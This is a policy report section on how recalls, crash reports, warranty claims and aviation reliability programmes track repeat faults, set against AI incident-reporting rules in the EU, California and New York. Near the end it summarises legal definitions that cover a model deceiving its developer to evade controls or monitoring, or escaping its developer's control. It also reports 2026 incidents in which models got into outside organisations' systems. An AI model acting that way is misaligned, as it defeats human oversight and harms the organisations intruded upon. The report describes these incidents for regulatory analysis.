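Medical device makers, carmakers and airlines have less choice about keeping such a record. The law requires them to report certain failures, and a regulator can order a correction. But to calculate a return rate from these reports, someone also has to know how much people used the product and recognise when a fault has come back after a repair.

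### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

In the United States, a medical device recall is the removal or correction of a product that breaks the laws the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. A device that is corrected can stay in the hospital. Manufacturers normally start recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a manufacturer fails to recall a device that endangers health (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*).

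*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices had 182 recalls between them, a mean of 3.0 each. The study counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one recall, and a single fault can lead to several recall numbers and affect several devices. The mean therefore doesn't show that a recalled device typically fails twice more after its first repair.

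If a company finds one fault in software that five of its scanners share, and the FDA issues two recall numbers that each cover all five, that counts as ten recalls, or two per scanner, for one fault. The mean of 3.0 also leaves out the 890 devices with no recalls. Across all 950 devices, the mean is 0.19. The standard deviation of 4.3 is large for counts that can't fall below one, so a few devices must account for many of the recalls.

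Seventy-nine of the 182 recalls (43.4 per cent) began within 12 months of clearance. This is about twice the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, often without a clinical trial. Recently cleared devices haven't had time for late recalls, which raises the share of early ones. However, the paper's survival estimates, which follow each device to its first recall and adjust for short follow-up, show a similar pattern. About 3.4 per cent of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1 per cent over the next two years and 1.7 per cent over the two after that.

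New devices also tend to have few users at first, so the risk per patient may have fallen even faster. Nobody can check this from the recall data, which give the number of units a recall covers but not how often doctors used them. The lack of usage data also limits the study's comparison of manufacturers. Publicly traded companies made 53.2 per cent of the devices but accounted for 91.8 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. These companies may also have more devices in use, and so more chances to find a fault.

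### Clinical evidence and problems with use

In the same study, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7). A newer analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes this link look less certain. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, counting each device once, and 43 of them had a recall.

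They used data from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), which checked whether each device's public documents reported a clinical study.

| Clinical study | Devices | With a recall | Estimated one-year risk for a typical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| None conducted | 218 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
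| Documents don't say | 180 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

The last column comes from a model that adjusts for the devices' other features, and its differences are much smaller than those in the raw rates. For missing information, the hazard ratio was 1.39, meaning a 39 per cent higher rate of recall at any given time. Its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes 1, or no difference. Ren and colleagues still describe the risk as higher, because they required only an 80 per cent probability that the ratio was above 1. Their model also shrinks uncertain effects towards no effect, so it may understate a real one. The clearest result was that devices combining software with equipment had over four times the hazard of software alone.

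Ren and colleagues write that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but their data support a weaker claim. Of the 31 devices with reports of such problems in regulators' databases, 12 had a recall, compared with 31 recalls among the other 872 devices. The hazard ratio was 3.33, with an interval from 0.97 to 10.71. The analysis recorded whether a device had ever had such a report, so some reports may have followed the recall or resulted from its publicity. Some of the data also came from European notices announcing manufacturers' corrective action, which may concern the same repair as the American recall.

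The causes that manufacturers give the FDA look very different. Of the 162 recalls that Chen, Teng and colleagues classified, only two had use error as the root cause, while 68 (42 per cent) had software design. Both findings could be right, because a nurse misreading a confusing screen can be classed as a use error or a design problem. Anyone counting recurrences of the same cause would need to decide which to record.

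In another 37 recalls, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause. Lee and colleagues found that 108 of their 182 recalls remained open, 20 of them for more than three years. While a recall is open, the repair may not have reached every user, so a new failure isn't necessarily a recurrence. A recurrence can also be hard to spot if the fault returns in a different product. Windecker and colleagues point out that FDA rules don't stop a manufacturer from using a voluntarily recalled device as the basis for clearing a new one, and someone searching by device name could miss the connection.

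### Crash reports without mileage

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports on two kinds of automation. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the reporting rules as of May 2026, when the agency sought approval to continue them for three more years.

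Manufacturers and operators named in an NHTSA order (106 of them in May) must report crashes, but drivers do not have to. A crash counts if the system was on at the time or during the 30 seconds before.

| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or the crash involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit | Within five days | Within five days |
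| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The deadline runs from the day the company hears of a crash, even if the source is an unverified complaint or a news story. This gets evidence to investigators while it is fresh, but some of the reported claims turn out to be wrong.

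NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. These totals can't show which is safer, because companies have to report minor crashes for only one of the two and NHTSA doesn't collect mileage for either. When some commenters asked it to collect mileage, the agency replied that the reporting scheme is an early warning of possible defects, not a way to compare technologies, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding individual crashes that need attention, but not for detecting a gradual rise in the crash rate.

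Changes to the reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025, according to NHTSA. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised it because companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. Reports on Level 2 systems should therefore have fallen that summer even if the cars crashed just as often. NHTSA kept the 30-second rule partly because changing it would make trends harder to compare, and the same argument applies to towing. An analyst could keep the counts comparable by including only crashes that every version of the rules covered.

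The agency also declined to collect near misses because that would give companies more work. This leaves fewer events for detecting degradation.

### Warranty claims and failed repairs

Crash reports are too rare to show whether most repairs work, but each warranty repair also creates a record. Large manufacturers must send NHTSA quarterly counts of warranty claims, customer complaints and field reports, along with the number of vehicles they made. The production figures give a rough measure of exposure, counted in vehicles rather than miles driven.

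Each car has a unique identification number, so a manufacturer can see whether the same car comes back for the same part. Suppose 10,000 cars have a faulty camera that leads to 20 claims a month, or 2 per 1,000 cars. After a recall, garages repair 8,000 of them, and claims fall to 12 a month. A manufacturer that looked only at the total might assume the remaining claims come from unrepaired cars.

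| | Cars | Claims a month | Claims per 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recall | 10,000 | 20 | 2 |
| After the recall, repaired | 8,000 | 8 | 1 |
| After the recall, not repaired | 2,000 | 4 | 2 |

Two thirds of the claims come from repaired cars. The repair has halved the rate but fixed only part of the fault. For an AI system, the version field in the incident record serves the same purpose as the car's repair history.

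Warranty data also have gaps. Claims stop when the warranty runs out, so they miss later faults, and a driver who restarts the car and keeps driving makes no claim. Over-the-air software updates involve no garage visit to record. NHTSA tracks these corrections through its recall system, whether the manufacturer sends an update or asks owners to visit a garage. It can order a recall if the manufacturer won't start one and investigate whether a repair was adequate.

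Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 shows why that second power matters. Tesla sent the cars a software update with stronger controls to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into the update, partly because some updated cars had crashed. Two million cars will have some crashes whatever their software, so those crashes didn't prove that the update had failed. To measure its effect, investigators would need to compare crash rates per mile driven with Autopilot on similar roads before and after the update.

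### What California adds

California has collected the mileage that the federal scheme leaves out, which let researchers estimate the disengagement rates described earlier. Companies testing driverless cars there must report collisions and hold a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can take cars off the road quickly by suspending the permit, as it did with Cruise's in 2023, but a suspension doesn't require the company to repair them.

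Since July 2026, a state law has also let police send a company a notice when its driverless car appears to break a traffic rule. The company must pass the notice on to the department. These notices don't depend on the company detecting the failure, but their number will vary partly with how closely police watch driverless cars.

The state's data collection may not last, because NHTSA says its policy is to replace differing state rules with consistent federal ones. If federal rules took over without adding mileage reporting, the public would lose the only large record from which outsiders have calculated return-like rates for an AI system.

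### Alert levels for aircraft parts

Airlines have the best measure of exposure, because they log every flight hour and every take-off. US rules require them to keep checking how well their maintenance works. Many do so through a *reliability programme*, which tracks how often each type of part fails or needs unplanned replacement, usually per 1,000 flight hours. When the rate passes an *alert level*, the airline has to investigate.

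Airlines usually set the alert level at two or three standard deviations above the part's past average. Suppose an airline has 200 pumps of one type, each flying 300 hours a month, and mechanics remove a pump early once every 5,000 hours on average. The pumps fly 60,000 hours a month in total, so the airline should expect 12 early removals a month, or 0.2 per 1,000 hours. If removals are random and independent, the standard deviation is about 3.5 removals, and an alert level two standard deviations above the average is about 19 removals a month, or 0.32 per 1,000 hours.

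Chance alone would produce 19 or more removals in about 3.7 per cent of months. An airline that tracks 100 types of part this way would get about four false alerts a month. The airline can manage that many if an engineer first reads the removal records, but not if each alert leads to new work on the whole fleet.

As with any baseline, recalculating the level every year can hide slow deterioration, but a level set when the aircraft were new may be too strict once they are old.

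### Repeat defects and parts that pass their tests

A fleet-wide rate can look normal even when one aircraft has a recurring defect, so pilots write each defect in that aircraft's technical log, and mechanics record what they did about it. An airline might flag any defect that appears three times on the same aircraft in 15 days. A specialist then takes over, so that the next mechanics don't repeat a quick fix that has already failed twice.

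Repeat faults are hardest to resolve when the faulty part seems to work. A pilot reports a fault, mechanics replace the suspect part, and the workshop tests it and finds nothing wrong. The part goes back into stock as "no fault found" and then fails on another aircraft. Engineers call a part that keeps doing this a *rogue unit*. The workshop may miss the fault because it appears only when the part is cold or vibrating, and the test doesn't reproduce those conditions.

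Repeating the same test is poor protection. If a test reveals a fault 30 per cent of the time, a faulty part will pass three separate tests 34 per cent of the time. Tracking each part by its serial number works better. Suppose the airline has to remove one of its 200 pumps after less than 200 hours three times in a row. The chance of this happening to a normal pump is about 1 in 17,000, so the airline has good reason to scrap the pump even if it passes every test. The fleet's alert level would rarely reveal such a pump, because failing every 200 hours adds at most about 1.4 removals a month to the fleet's usual 12.

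The part may also not be the cause. If a second pump soon fails in the same position on the same aircraft, the cause is more likely to be the wiring or a neighbouring part. Mechanics can tell whether the pump is to blame by checking whether the fault recurs when that pump is fitted to another aircraft or remains on the original one.

Developers can use the same reasoning. If one workshop's copy of the maintenance assistant keeps failing and engineers can't reproduce the fault, they can load that workshop's manuals into another copy. If the second copy fails in the same way, the manuals are probably the cause. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the first copy's settings or tools. To make this comparison, developers need a separate incident history for each copy, including incidents that engineers marked "not reproduced".

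### Separating reports from punishment

Aviation also collects reports of near misses, which NHTSA doesn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries and singles out the Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, handed the system to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or crews and can promise anonymity.

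Wei and Heim argue that schemes for learning from incidents need a different design from schemes for holding companies to account, because people report less when a report can lead to a fine. Aviation therefore divides the work among agencies. NASA collects voluntary reports, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, and the FAA can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying an aircraft. Airlines must also report certain serious faults, such as engine fires, to the FAA.

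The voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody knows what share of near misses crews report. They are useful for showing how things went wrong. An AI regulator that wanted both descriptions and rates would probably need a protected channel for describing incidents, along with mandatory reporting of how many incidents occurred and how much the systems were used.

### The EU AI Act

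The EU AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems most heavily. Article 72 requires the provider of such a system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) to monitor it after release, following a written plan, and to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the aim is to let providers learn from the system's use and take any corrective action in time.

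Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to national authorities. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or the environment.

These are maximum periods, counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule preserves the version that failed, which engineers need for a regression test. Authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system.

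The start dates are confusing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part of the Act, and an online copy of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats both articles as in force since that date for AI in many regulated products.

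The reporting duties seem likely to have little practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest, because a provider probably cannot have a high-risk system to report on before the rules that define one apply. A cautious provider would still prepare to meet the duties now.

If a provider lawfully put a type of system on the market before the relevant date, the Act does not apply to it until its design changes significantly. This saves providers from having to redo finished products, but it could also discourage thorough repairs, because a provider might prefer a series of small fixes to a redesign that would bring the whole system under the Act.

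The maintenance assistant might not count as high-risk. According to the Omnibus, a system intended solely to assist users doesn't have a safety function. The new definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people, so a wrong torque setting could still affect the assistant's classification, but only if the assistant counts as a component.

### Whether the Act requires a return rate

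Neither article requires a provider to report exposure or to track whether a fault has come back after a repair. A good monitoring plan would still include both. The Commission originally had to issue a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. Two providers can therefore choose different measures of exposure, or none, and an authority that receives ten reports from each would then have no common basis for comparing them.

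Grouping incidents into one report could also hide repeats, because a fault that returned three times could look like one event. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, states that a provider may report several similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. The summary seems to mix the rules for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models, so it is unclear how widely this applies. An authority that allows grouping should at least ask for the number of incidents and the date of any repair between them.

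Under Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could affect a device's balance of benefits and risks. They must also state in advance how they will test for such an increase and over what period. Article 73 of the AI Act covers only individual serious incidents, so a provider whose system produced twice as many minor errors as last year, with no serious harm, would not have to report the increase.

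### California and New York

Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. New York has since joined them. The California and New York laws apply to "frontier" developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

California's law, SB 53, applies to *critical safety incidents*. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds:

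- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

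The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition but sets a 72-hour deadline.

Unlike the others, the fourth kind doesn't require any harm, so it covers some near misses. The criteria for the others are strict. In the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories, models got into outside organisations' systems, but the public accounts mention no deaths or injuries. Most of those incidents would probably count only if the model had also deceived its developer outside such a test.

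Like the EU articles, the two state laws require neither exposure data nor a record of whether a fault has returned. The missing record of repeats matters more, because an incident rate would mean little for events this rare and severe. If a developer repaired a model's controls after one reportable incident and a second one followed, the state would need to know whether the same weakness was responsible, but neither law requires the developer to say. Both states enforce their laws mainly through fines, so even a state that discovered a failed repair would have limited means of forcing a better one.

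### How the fields compare

The table sets American rules for devices, cars and aircraft beside the rules and usual practice for AI.

| Field | Who must report | Exposure | How repeats come to light | Who can force a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Manufacturers; clinicians may also report | Units covered by a recall, but not how often people use them | Recall numbers and device names, plus an investigation of the cause | The FDA, by ordering a recall |
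| Cars | Companies named in NHTSA's order, for crashes; large manufacturers, for warranty claims | Production figures; no mileage in federal crash reports | Each car's identification number and repair history | NHTSA, by ordering a recall |
| Aircraft | Airlines, for certain serious faults; crews may report near misses | Flight hours and take-offs | Technical logs and the serial numbers of parts | The FAA, through an airworthiness directive |
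| High-risk AI in the EU | Providers, for serious incidents, once the rules apply | Not required | Not required | National authorities, by ordering correction, withdrawal or recall |
| Frontier AI in California and New York | Developers, for critical safety incidents | Not required | Not required | The states can seek fines, but have no clear power to order a repair |
| Most other AI systems | Usually nobody | The developer's own logs, if it keeps them | The developer's own incident records, if it links them | Usually only the developer; customers can stop using the system |
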